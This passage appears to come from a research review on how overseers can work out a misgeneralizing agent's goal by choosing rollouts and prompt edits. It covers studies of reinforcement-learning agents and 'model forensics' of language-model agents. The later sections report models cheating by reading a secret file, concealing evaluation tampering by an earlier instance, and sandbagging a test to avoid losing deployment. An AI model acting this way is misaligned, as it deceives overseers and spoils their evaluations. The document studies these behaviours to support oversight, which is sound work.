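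Scores could also help overseers identify the cause. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took a single maze, put the cheese in each of 122 positions in turn, and colored each position on a map by the agent's average score. Only the cheese's position changes, and the map covers its whole range. If high scores cluster around the corner, an overseer might suspect that the agent heads for the corner and picks up cheese on the way. The researchers used the maps to compare training methods and did not test whether people can identify the agent's proxy goal from them.

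### Six criteria for a pair of trajectories

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, combine several of these ideas in a single score. They want to explain a reward function that a program has inferred from demonstrations. A user sees two short stretches of behavior that begin in the same state, an original $t_o$ and a counterfactual $t_c$, along with the average reward that the function gives to each. The program looks for pairs that do well on six criteria:

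- **Validity.** The rewards should differ a lot, so the program maximizes $|R(t_o)-R(t_c)|$.
- **Proximity.** The states and actions in the two stretches should be similar.
- **Diversity.** A new pair should differ from earlier ones in its length, its starting time, and whether the counterfactual earns more or less than the original.
- **State importance.** The pair should start where the policy strongly prefers some actions, measured by low entropy, as with critical states.
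- **Realisticness.** The counterfactual should be something that an agent trained on this reward might do. The program approximates this by maximizing $R(t_c)-R(t_o)$.
- **Sparsity.** Both stretches should be short.

The program rescales each criterion $c_i$ to lie between 0 and 1 and maximizes the weighted sum $\rho=\sum_i\omega_i c_i$. Wehner and colleagues tried 30 random sets of weights to find good ones. They trained a small neural network on 800 pairs generated with each set and measured how well it predicted the rewards of new pairs. They did not test the pairs on people. The scene was a simulated burning building, which the network received as 46 prepared features, such as the average distance from an object.

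The network tended to learn most from sets with a high weight on validity. Sparsity made little difference or even did harm, yet the best set gave it a weight of 0.85, with 0.98 each for validity and proximity and only 0.30 for realisticness. Wehner and colleagues think the high weight on sparsity may be a fluke. Even with the best method of generating pairs, the correlation between predicted and actual rewards was at most 0.60.

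A person can't keep track of 46 features, so short and similar pairs may matter much more to people than to the network. The strong result for validity and proximity fits the case for contrastive pairs, in which a small change leads to a large difference. But validity measures a difference in reward, and the overseer of a misgeneralizing agent usually has only the intended reward. A large difference in intended reward shows harm, as regret does. To calculate validity with the proxy reward, the overseer would already have to know the proxy. Realisticness could be a disadvantage, since likely behavior often fits both the proxy and the intended goal.

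### What each rule requires, and the experiment nobody has run

The rules differ in what somebody must have before using them, and the studies differ in what they asked people to judge.

| Rule | What it requires | What people judged | Closest level of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical states (Huang and colleagues) | The agent's action probabilities or values | Whether to take control | Noticing a failure |
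| HIGHLIGHTS (Septon and colleagues) | The agent's action values | Which of two rewards it prefers | Naming the goal, with options given |
| Spread of states (Frost and colleagues) | A simulator and an exploration policy | What the agent does next | Predicting behavior |
| Disagreement (Amitai and Amir) | A second policy and both agents' values | Which agent is better, or shows a trait more | Noticing a failure, or naming the goal with options given |
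| Largest score difference (Solomon and colleagues) | A second policy and the intended reward | Whether an update helped | Noticing a failure |

None of these studies tested whether people could tell a wrong goal from incompetence. To do so, an overseer would need rollouts that test the agent's skill separately from its goal, and no rule in the table selects rollouts for that purpose.

It also appears that no published study has shown people an agent with a known misgeneralized proxy and varied how the rollouts were chosen. Septon and colleagues varied the choice of clips and asked about priorities, but their agents pursued the rewards they had been trained on. Towers and colleagues asked people to name an agent's goal, but they compared kinds of explanation, and their agents also pursued their training rewards.

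*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a related study with 82 people. It compared 11 rules for choosing clips, such as showing the agent's most or least frequent states. One of its three Frogger agents was trained with a deliberately distorted reward, losing 10,000 points for dying in the river, twice what it could gain by reaching a lily pad. In 2,000 test games, this agent never jumped into the water and never got a frog across. It lost 3,604 lives to cars and the other 2,396 by running out of moves. The choice of clips significantly affected where people thought the agents spent their time. But the study asked people which parts of the game each agent found difficult and how good it was, not what it was trying to do or avoid. The agent's fault also came from its training reward, so this was not goal misgeneralization.

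Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing technology. They could take the CoinRun agent and show several groups the same number of rollouts from the same set of altered levels, using a different rule to choose each group's rollouts. Participants would first say in their own words what the agent pursues, then predict what it does at a passable wall. Another group should see no rollouts, so that researchers can tell whether a rule helped people or only misled them less than the other rules did.

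## Choosing rollouts to correct the overseer's present belief

How much a rollout teaches an overseer depends on what the overseer already believes, but rules that choose rollouts by coverage, importance or score ignore those beliefs. If the CoinRun agent runs through a passable end wall, an overseer who thought it was seeking the wall will be surprised and have to give up that diagnosis, while one who already thought it moves right will learn little. Several researchers have therefore tried to model what a person expects, so that a program can pick examples that contradict a mistaken expectation.

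### A robot and two patches of mud

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes the method that best fits this problem. Its example is a robot that delivers packages. The robot loses 1 point for each step and 3 for crossing a patch of mud. A person watching knows that steps and mud may affect the robot's score, but not by how much.

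The person first sees the robot take two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, and can infer that mud is at least as bad as two steps. It could be much worse, so the person might expect the robot to take four extra steps to get around two patches. Instead, the robot walks straight through, which shows that a patch of mud isn't much worse than two steps.

The robot loses 2 points on the two-step detour and avoids losing 3 in the mud, so the detour is worth taking. On the longer detour it would lose 4. If the direct path crossed both patches, the robot would lose 6 points there and should still go around. The example therefore works only if the direct path crosses one patch, for instance because the two lie side by side across the robot's way. In AIhub's *Interview with Mike Lee* (2024), Lee describes the robot crossing a long patch of mud "along its shorter axis", which fits this reading. The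 two demonstrations then show that the penalty for crossing a patch of mud is between the penalties for two and four steps.

### How the program picks a demonstration

The program assumes that the robot's reward is a weighted sum of features. In the delivery task, the weights are −3 for mud, 3.5 for recharging the battery and −1 for each step. Only their proportions matter, so the program considers only weight vectors of length 1, which form the surface of a sphere. Some region $B$ of this surface contains the weights the person might currently believe in. At the start, $B$ is the half of the sphere where steps have a negative weight. The program then proceeds as follows:

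1. It draws a sample of weights from $B$.
2. For every available situation and every sampled set of weights, it works out the best path. This is the path that a person with that belief would expect.
3. It compares the expected path with the robot's actual path. Since the robot acts optimally, its own path must be worth at least as much under the true weights $\mathbf w$:
$$\mathbf w^\top\big(\mu_{\text{robot}}-\mu_{\text{expected}}\big)\ge 0,$$
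where $\mu$ adds up the features along a path.
4. It removes from $B$ all weights that violate these inequalities, which leaves a smaller region $B'$.
5. It shows the person the demonstration with the largest ratio $\text{area}(B)/\text{area}(B')$.
6. It assumes that the person has drawn the same conclusions, replaces $B$ with $B'$, and starts again. It stops when no demonstration would shrink the region further.

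In the mud example, the short detour gives $w_{\text{mud}}\le 2w_{\text{step}}$, and the walk through the mud gives $w_{\text{mud}}\ge 4w_{\text{step}}$. The true weights satisfy both, because −3 lies between −4 and −2.

A simplified calculation shows how the value of a demonstration depends on what the person already believes. Without the battery, the possible weights form a circle, and the initial belief covers 180 degrees of it. The short detour reduces this to 26.6 degrees, a factor of 6.8, and the walk through the mud then reduces it to 12.5 degrees, a further factor of 2.1. If the person saw the walk through the mud first, it would reduce the region only from 180 to 166 degrees, a factor of 1.08. Few of the initial beliefs penalize mud heavily enough for the person to have expected a four-step detour, so the walk would surprise hardly anyone.

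Earlier methods instead compared the robot's path with paths that contain a single wrong action. In some of these paths, the robot avoids the mud at first and walks through it later. No set of weights would lead to such a path, so a person is unlikely to have it in mind.

The procedure requires information about what the robot does in each situation, but not why, so a program could try something similar with an agent whose goal nobody knows. It would run the policy in many altered levels, simulate an agent with the goal the overseer thinks the policy has, and look for levels where the two behave differently. If the overseer thinks the goal is to reach the end wall, the program would find a level with a displaced coin and a passable wall. It would also find a level with altered contrast, where behavior differs only because the agent becomes incompetent, so the overseer would still have to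 check that the agent remained capable.

### Better on hard questions, worse on easy ones

Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people and removed four as outliers. Each participant watched five to seven demonstrations in each of three grid games, then predicted the robot's best path in six new situations per game. About half saw demonstrations that the program had chosen using its model of their beliefs, and the rest saw ones chosen by the earlier method.

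The belief-based demonstrations raised success on hard questions from 37% to 44% (p = 0.048) but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002). The overall difference was not significant (p = 0.49). People who saw the belief-based demonstrations also reported more mental effort, replayed demonstrations slightly more often and took longer on each question.

A question counted as hard if few of the beliefs a person might plausibly hold predicted the right path. An overseer needs to do well on hard questions because a roughly correct idea of the agent's goal is often enough to predict its behavior in ordinary levels.

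Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected. Their experiment also compared demonstrations that introduced the features gradually with ones that could involve all of them from the start, and the results support this explanation. Among people with belief-based demonstrations, those who got the features gradually answered 91% of the easy questions correctly, about as many as with the earlier method. Those who got them all at once answered 75% correctly, which accounts for the whole loss. However, introducing the features gradually did not make learning feel easier, and combining it with belief-based selection led to the highest effort ratings.

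Lee's doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024), describes an earlier study in which people rated the demonstrations with the highest calculated information as the least informative. Lee therefore distinguishes how much a demonstration should reduce a person's uncertainty from how much it actually does.

In CoinRun, a single rollout can separate all three candidate goals if the coin is halfway through the level and the agent can pass through the end wall. But an overseer who still believes the agent's goal is the coin would see it run past the coin and then through a wall, and might dismiss the run as a malfunction. It may be better to move the coin in one rollout and make the wall passable in the next, so that the overseer has to revise one belief at a time. Nobody seems to have tested this on overseers.

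### Checking what the person has learned

The program's model becomes inaccurate if people don't learn what it predicted they would. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) therefore adds tests. After each group of demonstrations, the person predicts the robot's path in a new situation. If the prediction is wrong, the program shows the correct path, then a new demonstration that addresses the mistake, and then tests the person again.

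The program also represents the person's beliefs differently, as a large set of possible weights, called particles, each with a probability. A demonstration lowers the probability of particles that conflict with it but doesn't delete them, so the program can return to a belief it had nearly ruled out. If a person's answers contradict the model of their beliefs strongly enough, the program resets the model.

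The study had 68 people in each of three groups. Their score was the average regret of the paths they predicted.

| What participants got | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, with a test and feedback after each lesson | 0.29 |
| The same, plus new demonstrations and tests after mistakes | 0.24 |

The full program reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027), although the typical number of demonstrations and tests was the same. The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the benefit came from the harder of two games. The groups rated their own understanding about equally, so people in the full program apparently didn't notice how much more they had learned.

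These results are a good reason to test overseers, but they don't show that a more accurate model of the overseers' beliefs helped. All three groups saw demonstrations chosen using a model of their beliefs, and the groups that took tests also practiced the task on which the researchers later scored them. Separating these explanations would require giving some participants tests and feedback without using their answers to choose demonstrations.

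An overseer could get similar feedback even if nobody knew the agent's goal. The overseer would predict what the agent does in an altered level, and running the policy would show whether the prediction was right.

This kind of practice may help even someone who has the right diagnosis. In another comparison in Lee's thesis, people who were given the robot's numerical weights directly predicted its paths less well than people who went through the full program, though they found their method easier to use.

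### When the program misjudges the overseer

A program that chooses rollouts for a particular overseer may be wrong about what that overseer believes. Suppose it assumes the overseer thinks the CoinRun agent's goal is to reach the coin, when the overseer thinks the goal is to reach the end wall. The program would show the agent running past coins in one level after another. The overseer would predict every run correctly and might become more confident that the goal is the wall, although none of these runs distinguishes that goal from "move right".

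*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on the harm such mistakes cause. The study's 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people with different goals and levels of fitness. They answered five questions alone, then 14 on which most groups had AI advice, then another five alone.

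One group read only the reasons for the AI's suggestion. Other groups read why the suggestion was better than an alternative. In one of these groups, the alternative was an answer that people were likely to give, according to a model of the average person. In another, the program picked the alternative at random. In a third, participants answered first, and the explanation then compared the suggestion with each participant's own answer.

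| Explanation | Correct answers afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 32% |
| Reasons for the suggestion only | 39% |
| Comparison with a random alternative | 41% |
| Comparison with the participant's own answer | 43% |
| Comparison with the predicted answer | 47% |

(The percentages are adjusted for how well people did on the first five questions.)

People learned significantly more from comparisons with the predicted answer than from reasons alone (p = 0.02). The advantage over random alternatives was less certain (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise from their list was usually fairly sensible. A wrong guess about the person may do more harm when it leads to an example unrelated to their actual mistake, as in CoinRun.

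Comparisons with people's own answers were no better than comparisons with predicted ones, which is more surprising because the program had the real answers and didn't have to predict them. Timing may be part of the reason, since people who had already answered felt less competent when the program then explained why its own choice was better. An overseer might react better to seeing a prediction fail in a rollout than to reading a criticism of it, but the study didn't test this.

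When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it chose the best exercise 14% of the time, versus 29% for people without advice. Explanations that compared the suggestion with the person's predicted answer didn't make people any less likely to follow wrong suggestions. An explanation that fits a person's likely mistake can evidently be persuasive even when its conclusion is false. A program that shows rollouts to overseers should therefore be cautious about adding its own account of the agent's goal.

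This study measured how well people learned to choose exercises, which is quite different from working out what an agent pursues. Its participants also read text instead of watching behavior.

### People who show and agents that only act

People adjust their behavior when they want someone else to understand it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model this as a choice of the path from which an observer would most easily infer the right reward. If $P_{\text{obs}}(R\mid j)$ is the probability that an observer gives to reward $R$ after seeing path $j$, then a person who is showing chooses that path with probability

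$$P_{\text{show}}(j\mid R)=\frac{P_{\text{obs}}(R\mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'}P_{\text{obs}}(R\mid j')^{\alpha}}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the person prefers clear paths. For example, suppose two equally short paths lead to a goal, and an observer would identify the goal with 90% probability after seeing one and 60% after seeing the other. Someone who just wants to reach the goal has no reason to prefer either, but someone who is showing picks the clearer path 60% of the time if $\alpha=1$ and about 98% of the time if $\alpha=10$.

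Two experiments with 60 people each supported the model. In one, people moved to one of three possible goals in a grid. The model predicted a difference on three trials. On those trials, people who had to show a partner where the reward was took the clearer path 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for people who only had to get there. In the other, colored tiles could be safe or dangerous. People who were demonstrating the task walked over a greater variety of safe colors and often went back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were only doing the task. A standard algorithm for inferring rewards also learned more from the people who were demonstrating.

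A trained agent such as the one in CoinRun is only doing the task. It does not choose its path to make its goal clear, so an overseer who reads a detour as a deliberate signal will be misled. Retraining the agent to signal its goal would produce a different policy from the one the overseer wants to understand, so the overseer can make the agent's behavior clearer only by choosing which levels to run it on.

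However, a program that picks rollouts because they contradict an overseer's expectation also gives a distorted picture of what the agent usually does. The cheese-seeking mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of its test mazes. Suppose an overseer expects it to go for the cheese, and the program shows ten rollouts in which it goes to the corner instead. Ten randomly picked mazes would all turn out this way only about once in 270,000 attempts, so an overseer who doesn't know how the program chose the rollouts would reasonably conclude that the mouse seeks the corner. Lee's robots always followed the best path for one fixed set of weights, so their demonstrations could not mislead people in this way. For trained networks, overseers should know how the program picked the rollouts and how often the agent behaves that way.

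### Telling people where to look

A program can also tell people which feature to pay attention to. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tests this with people teaching a robot arm to carry a mug. A person who concentrates on keeping the mug upright may carry it past a laptop at very different distances in different demonstrations, and the robot can't determine from these whether the distance is unimportant or the person just neglected it. The program looks for features that vary unusually widely between a person's demonstrations, then asks for new demonstrations that focus on those features.

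Twelve people taught a real robot arm. The researchers told them all four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from the laptop and from people. Before giving new demonstrations, each participant got a different kind of guidance in each of three rounds:

- a message naming the feature that the robot was uncertain about;
- a rollout of what the robot had learned so far;
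- a request for demonstrations without further guidance.

The robot's learned reward function improved by 0.021 on a normalized scale with the message, but got worse by 0.016 with the rollout and by 0.018 without guidance. After watching the rollout, people often misidentified the neglected feature, although they had only four objectives to choose from.

The advantage of the message is less certain than it appears from these numbers. The learning algorithm gave more weight to the named feature in the new demonstrations, and when Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The message always named the right feature, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a wrong one. The rollout was a single run of the robot's current behavior. A contrastive pair, such as one run with the laptop and one without it, might have made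 the neglected feature much easier to spot.

Naming a feature also drew attention away from the others. When the message was about distance to people, participants' average distances from the laptop varied more than three times as much as without guidance. They had been told to focus on the named feature, but overseers might do the same, much as people who commit to one contrast miss other patterns. A hint to watch the coin could lead an overseer to overlook what the agent does at the wall.

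### A feature nobody listed

Participants in both studies by Lee and colleagues knew from the start which features could affect the robot's reward and only had to learn how much each one mattered. An overseer of a misgeneralizing agent may never have thought of the feature the agent responds to, in which case the program's model of the overseer would omit that feature too.

Suppose instead that the delivery robot's designers wanted it to avoid mud, but all the mud in training lay in the shade. The robot learned to avoid shade, and mud itself doesn't affect its behavior. The overseer's list includes mud and steps but is missing shade.

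| Situation | What the robot does | What the overseer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Mud in the shade, two-step detour available | Goes around | Mud costs at least two steps |
| Mud in the sun, four-step detour available | Goes through | Mud costs at most four steps |
| Mud in the sun, two-step detour available | Goes through | Mud costs at most two steps |

The true penalty for mud is zero, which is not among the overseer's candidates. The first two rollouts still seem to fit. The overseer has used them to narrow the penalty to between two and four steps, and by the program's calculation has learned as much as in the original example. Whenever the true candidate is missing, further evidence can make the overseer more confident in a wrong answer.

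The third rollout leaves only one possibility, that the robot's penalty for mud equals exactly two steps and it has no preference between the routes. This should make the overseer suspicious, but the program would rate the rollout as highly as possible, because the remaining region has no area and the calculated gain is infinite. The particle version would lower the probability of every conflicting belief and might reset its model, but it would still have no particle representing a robot that avoids shade.

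A program can look for failed predictions without such a list. The overseer could draw the path they expect the robot to take in varied situations, and the program could run the policy and return the situations where the robot took a different path. This is more work for the overseer, because the program can't calculate what they expect unless someone has expressed it in terms the program can use. But an overseer who expects the robot to avoid mud would be wrong about every patch of mud in the sun, whether or not anyone had thought of shade.

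The overseer would still have to notice what these patches had in common. Pairs of rollouts showing the same mud in shade and in sun would make this obvious, but someone would first have to think of changing the light.

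## Counterfactual runs of language-model agents

In a simulated world, an overseer can move a patch of mud from the shade into the sun without changing anything else. This is much harder with a language-model agent, a program in which a language model reads text and chooses actions such as opening a file or sending an email. The agent's situation consists of a prompt, files and tools, and changing one sentence can change the meaning of several others.

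The right fix depends on why the model misbehaved. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. If the model was confused, and perhaps only trying to speed up the system, blocking destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough. If it was deliberately subverting oversight, it would get around the block.

In 2026, Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda published several investigations of such ambiguous behavior on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They call this model forensics. They read many rollouts, including the reasoning the model writes before acting, and listed motives that could explain its behavior. Then they edited the prompt or the files so that different motives would lead to different results. Nobody knows the true motives in these cases, or whether the behavior came from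 goal misgeneralization, so the investigations show how an expert might proceed but not how often the method finds the right answer.

### Edits, rates and single runs

One test shows how an edit can change more than intended. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 15 guesses to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024. After each guess, it got a hint to go higher or lower, but the hint was wrong 30% of the time. The program's code also revealed which file contained the number, and the model cheated by reading that file in 76.8% of runs. To find out whether the seriousness of the test mattered, the researchers presented it as a casual guessing game, and cheating fell to 56.5%. But the model, in its reasoning, also treated the task more often as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The drop may therefore understate how much the seriousness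 of the test mattered.

The same prompt also produces different behavior on different runs, so an overseer has to compare rates. Suppose the behavior occurs at rate $p_1$ with the original prompt and $p_2$ with the edited one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the overseer needs roughly

$$n=\frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

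runs of each version. A drop from 65% to 35% takes about 40 runs, and a drop from 65% to 59% takes about 1,000. Nobody can watch that many, so another language model usually classifies the runs.

A rate can also hide large differences between runs. A related model, Kimi K2.5, cheated in only 6 of 99 runs of the number game. When the researchers took the opening paragraph of the model's reasoning from one of these six runs and let the model continue from there, it cheated in 25 of 29 new runs. Overseers could easily misjudge the model's usual behavior from one or two complete runs, and they couldn't tell from the 6% rate alone that the outcome depends so heavily on how the reasoning starts.

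### The funding email

In the most detailed investigation, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. In the company's files, it found a legal review showing that the main client, a government agency, used the product to monitor an ethnic minority. Kimi K2.5 added a warning about this to the email in 65% of runs, while DeepSeek v3.2 never did. The researchers considered motives including concern for human rights, legal duty and protecting investors.

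| Change to the prompt or files | Runs with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Surveillance content replaced with unremarkable content | 0% |
| Ethical content removed, with vehicles monitored instead of people | 35% |
| Sentence about an unsupervised workflow removed | 51% |
| Statement added that investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| Statement added that the operations are lawful | 56% |
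| Company moved from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
| Warning added that disclosure would seriously damage the company | 64% |
| Several factors removed together | about 3% |

The drop to 0% shows that the model was reacting to the legal review, but it hardly helps to identify the motive. With nothing troubling in the file, a model concerned about human rights, the law or investors would have had nothing to disclose. Removing only the ethical content is more informative, because the legal and financial concerns remain. This lowered the disclosure rate by 30 points, about three times as much as addressing the legal or the investor motive did. But 35% of runs still contained a disclosure, so ethical concern can't have been the only motive.

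Singh and colleagues also changed who would receive the email. The disclosure rate was 88% for the company's board, 65% for new investors and 56% for a company considering an acquisition. It was much lower for a reporter (29%), a regulator (23%), an internal newsletter (16%) and landlords (11%). If the model's goal were simply to expose the surveillance, the rates for the reporter and the regulator should have been higher. The researchers conclude that its goal was to protect recipients who might make a financial decision without knowing the facts.

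That explanation fits the order well, but changing the recipient also changes whether the recipient is entitled to see a confidential file. A board, unlike a landlord, is entitled to read an internal legal review. The researchers could test this with a recipient who has a right to the information but no money at stake, such as an outside auditor.

The same edit can also have a different effect in another story. In a second story, the company's product helped displace people for a government building project. A general statement that this was lawful cut the disclosure rate from 62% to 33%, while a statement citing particular laws cut it only to 46%. The researchers could not explain why the vaguer statement had the larger effect. In a third story, about marketing nicotine to young adults, neither statement lowered the rate by more than 9 points. An overseer who had measured how much legality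 mattered in one story would have predicted its effect in the others badly.

### A factor hidden behind others

Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the disclosure rate by only 6 points, which was not a significant difference. An overseer who tested one factor at a time would probably have ruled out the country as a factor. The researchers tried the change again after removing several stronger factors, including the ethical and legal ones. They also varied a sentence in the legal review that suggested the company was misleading investors about its client.

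| Country | Sentence about misleading investors kept | Sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Relative to the top-left cell, removing the sentence alone raises the rate by 1 point, and changing the country alone lowers it by 5. If the two effects added up, making both changes would give a rate of 14%, but the actual rate was 3%. It seems that either the country or the sentence was enough to prompt some disclosures, so those disclosures still occurred when only one of the two was changed.

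The same difficulty arises with an agent that approaches anything yellow or any line, but here it appeared in a real model and affected a minority of runs. Testing every combination would take even more computation here, because each one needs many runs. Singh and colleagues removed the strongest factors and then tested the weaker ones again. This takes fewer runs, but it could miss a factor that matters only when one of the strong ones is present.

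### What the model gave as its reasons

An overseer could also ask a language model why it acted. In one version of the funding task, Kimi K2.5 had to write a justification whenever it changed the email. When it disclosed the surveillance, it mentioned protecting investors in nearly every run, legal compliance in about 97% and ethical concerns in 84%. Removing the ethical content had the largest effect, although ethics would rank last of the three by how often the model mentioned it.

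The model can list every consideration that supports its decision, including ones that would not have changed it, so how often it mentions a motive doesn't measure how much the motive matters. When the researchers made it rank five motives afterward, it most often put human rights first, with legal compliance second and investor protection fourth. This ranking agrees better with the results of the edits than the mention counts do, but without the edits an overseer would not have known which of the two to trust.

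The wording of a question can also decide the answer. For 70 runs in which the model had warned investors, the researchers asked it why and offered the options of protecting the recipient, holding the company accountable, and "other". It chose protecting the recipient all 70 times. The named options did not include an ethical objection to the surveillance, so the result provides little evidence of how important that motive was.

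Kimi K2 Thinking gave even less consistent answers about its cheating in the number game. It called its solution legitimate in 16 of 20 cases when asked directly after a run, but never when the researchers showed it the same kind of run as somebody else's.

### A deception with two conditions

DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, took a simple math test and found a note in its files. According to the note, an earlier instance of the same model had replaced the real questions with easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 then filled in a form with a question about whether it had noticed anything suspicious, and it answered no in 46.9% of runs.

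While reading the reasoning, the researchers noticed that R1 often wrote that it was the same model that had written the note and should therefore act consistently with it. This suggested an explanation other than the obvious one, concern about weapons. They tested it by attributing the tampering to a human whistleblower while keeping the reason for it the same.

| Who tampered, and why | Runs in which R1 concealed it |
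|---|---|
| An earlier instance, to prevent use in weapons | 46.9% |
| A human whistleblower, to prevent use in weapons | 7.4% |
| An earlier instance, for fun | 1 of 86 |

Changing the author cut R1's rate to about a sixth, while other models' rates fell by at most half. R1 expressed doubt about the note similarly often in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), which suggests that the drop didn't occur because R1 found a note from itself more believable. When the researchers repeatedly rejected sentences about the author's identity as R1 continued its reasoning, concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%.

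Singh and colleagues tentatively conclude that R1's main motive was consistency with its earlier self rather than ethical concern about weapons. The table supports only part of this. If consistency had been enough, R1 should also have concealed tampering that an earlier instance had done for fun. Concern about weapons wasn't enough either, since R1 should then have concealed the whistleblower's tampering. R1 seems to have needed both an earlier instance as the tamperer and a good reason for the tampering. Concealment also became much rarer when the researchers removed the note's closing appeal for understanding, so R1's apparent consistency may partly have been a response to that appeal.

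The researchers tried further combinations of authors and reasons on three models. With DeepSeek v3.2, which author led to more concealment depended on the reason. They write that they would have little confidence in predicting its behavior for untested combinations. By the strictest of the four levels of success, they had not fully understood that model even in this simple setting.

### Was o3 confused?

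The most disputed result concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Models given an arithmetic test found a document saying that if they scored above 50%, the developers would not deploy them and would erase their knowledge of arithmetic. R1 sandbagged in 60.5% of runs, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in 31.6%.

R1's reasoning often showed confusion about whether the user wanted it to do well, even though the sandbagging looks like self-protection. The prompt said the test would determine whether the model could be deployed, so failing on purpose could seem like what the user wanted. R1 still sandbagged in 34.9% of runs after a sentence was added asking for an accurate picture of the model's abilities, because it often gave the document priority over the new sentence. More thorough edits removed confusing wording or made it clear that the developers hadn't meant the model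 to see the document. Together, these edits cut sandbagging to 4.2% for R1 and to zero for o3. Singh and colleagues wrote that confusion fully explained both models' behavior, but they were less sure about o3, whose full reasoning they could not see.

In the comments on the post, a researcher who worked on an earlier study of o3 objected. That study varied the consequences of a high score, and o3 did not sandbag significantly when they were unrelated to deployment or to erased knowledge. The researcher argued that a model that was merely confused about how well to do should have sandbagged in those cases too. The researcher also argued that some set of edits can almost always make bad behavior disappear, so its disappearance doesn't show that the model was confused.

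One of the post's authors replied that only consequences about deployment conflicted with the opening of the prompt, so confusion could explain this pattern too. The author also defended the edits, saying that none of them told the model to do its best, and that the researchers had developed them on R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged, so they had not searched for edits that would make o3 look innocent. The critic then presented results from prompts that did not mention deployment, with 200 runs per version. In many of these, o3 still sandbagged when a high score would make it lose deployment or knowledge, but not otherwise. The post's author accepted that this answered the objection about the prompt and called the original conclusion about o3 poorly worded.

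The disagreement is about how well each edit separates the candidate motives. Clarifying what the user wants should stop a confused model from sandbagging. But it might also stop a model that sandbags to get deployed but still follows clearly stated wishes, so the likelihood ratio may be close to 1. Varying the consequences separates the motives better once the prompt no longer mentions deployment. For o3, this evidence suggests that avoiding the consequences was at least part of the motive, which is all the earlier study claimed. For R1, confusion remains a plausible explanation, but the post doesn't report the same test of consequences.

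### A key that opens nothing

An agent's runs can be hard to interpret even in a simpler situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's small model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids drawn in text characters and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

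The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it closer to the key. In another grid, a useless key lay on one of two equally short paths to the goal, and the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs.

This resembles the agent that kept collecting keys after it had enough to open every chest. Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. But their prompt also explained how keys and doors work and included the instruction that the model must get the key before it can open a door, even though these grids had no door. The model may instead have been following these irrelevant instructions. Running the same grids with a prompt that calls the key a meaningless mark would help separate the two explanations.

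The 67.3% also needs a baseline, because a model that already slightly preferred the path with the key would often have picked up the key by accident. Arghal and colleagues ran the same grid without the key but do not report how often the model took that path. That rate would serve as the baseline, as the invisible coin does in CoinRun. They do report that routes with and without the key overlapped only partly, so the key probably had some influence.

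### Can people predict the effect of an edit?

Experts ran these investigations and designed their own edits. Nobody compared them with other overseers, or compared overseers who saw different edits. A few recent studies do test whether people or programs can predict a language model's behavior on altered inputs.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer. They then predicted its answer to an altered question, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The small gain in accuracy could be due to chance or to having a second try, though Hong and Roth describe the explanations as helpful.

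The kind of alteration mattered far more than the explanation:

| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A word like "all" became "some", or the reverse | 82% | 84% |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| A key term replaced with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| A background assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |

Reversing an assumption can, for example, turn a question about whether the king of France visited Berlin into one about a president in a France without a king. People predicted GPT-4's answers to these questions less accurately than chance. Many said they could not tell how GPT-4 would react to the new condition because its explanation was about something else. In other cases, a plausible detail in the explanation led people to abandon a correct prediction. An overseer who can predict GPT-4's answers after small changes in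 wording might therefore still fail when an edit changes the situation more substantially.

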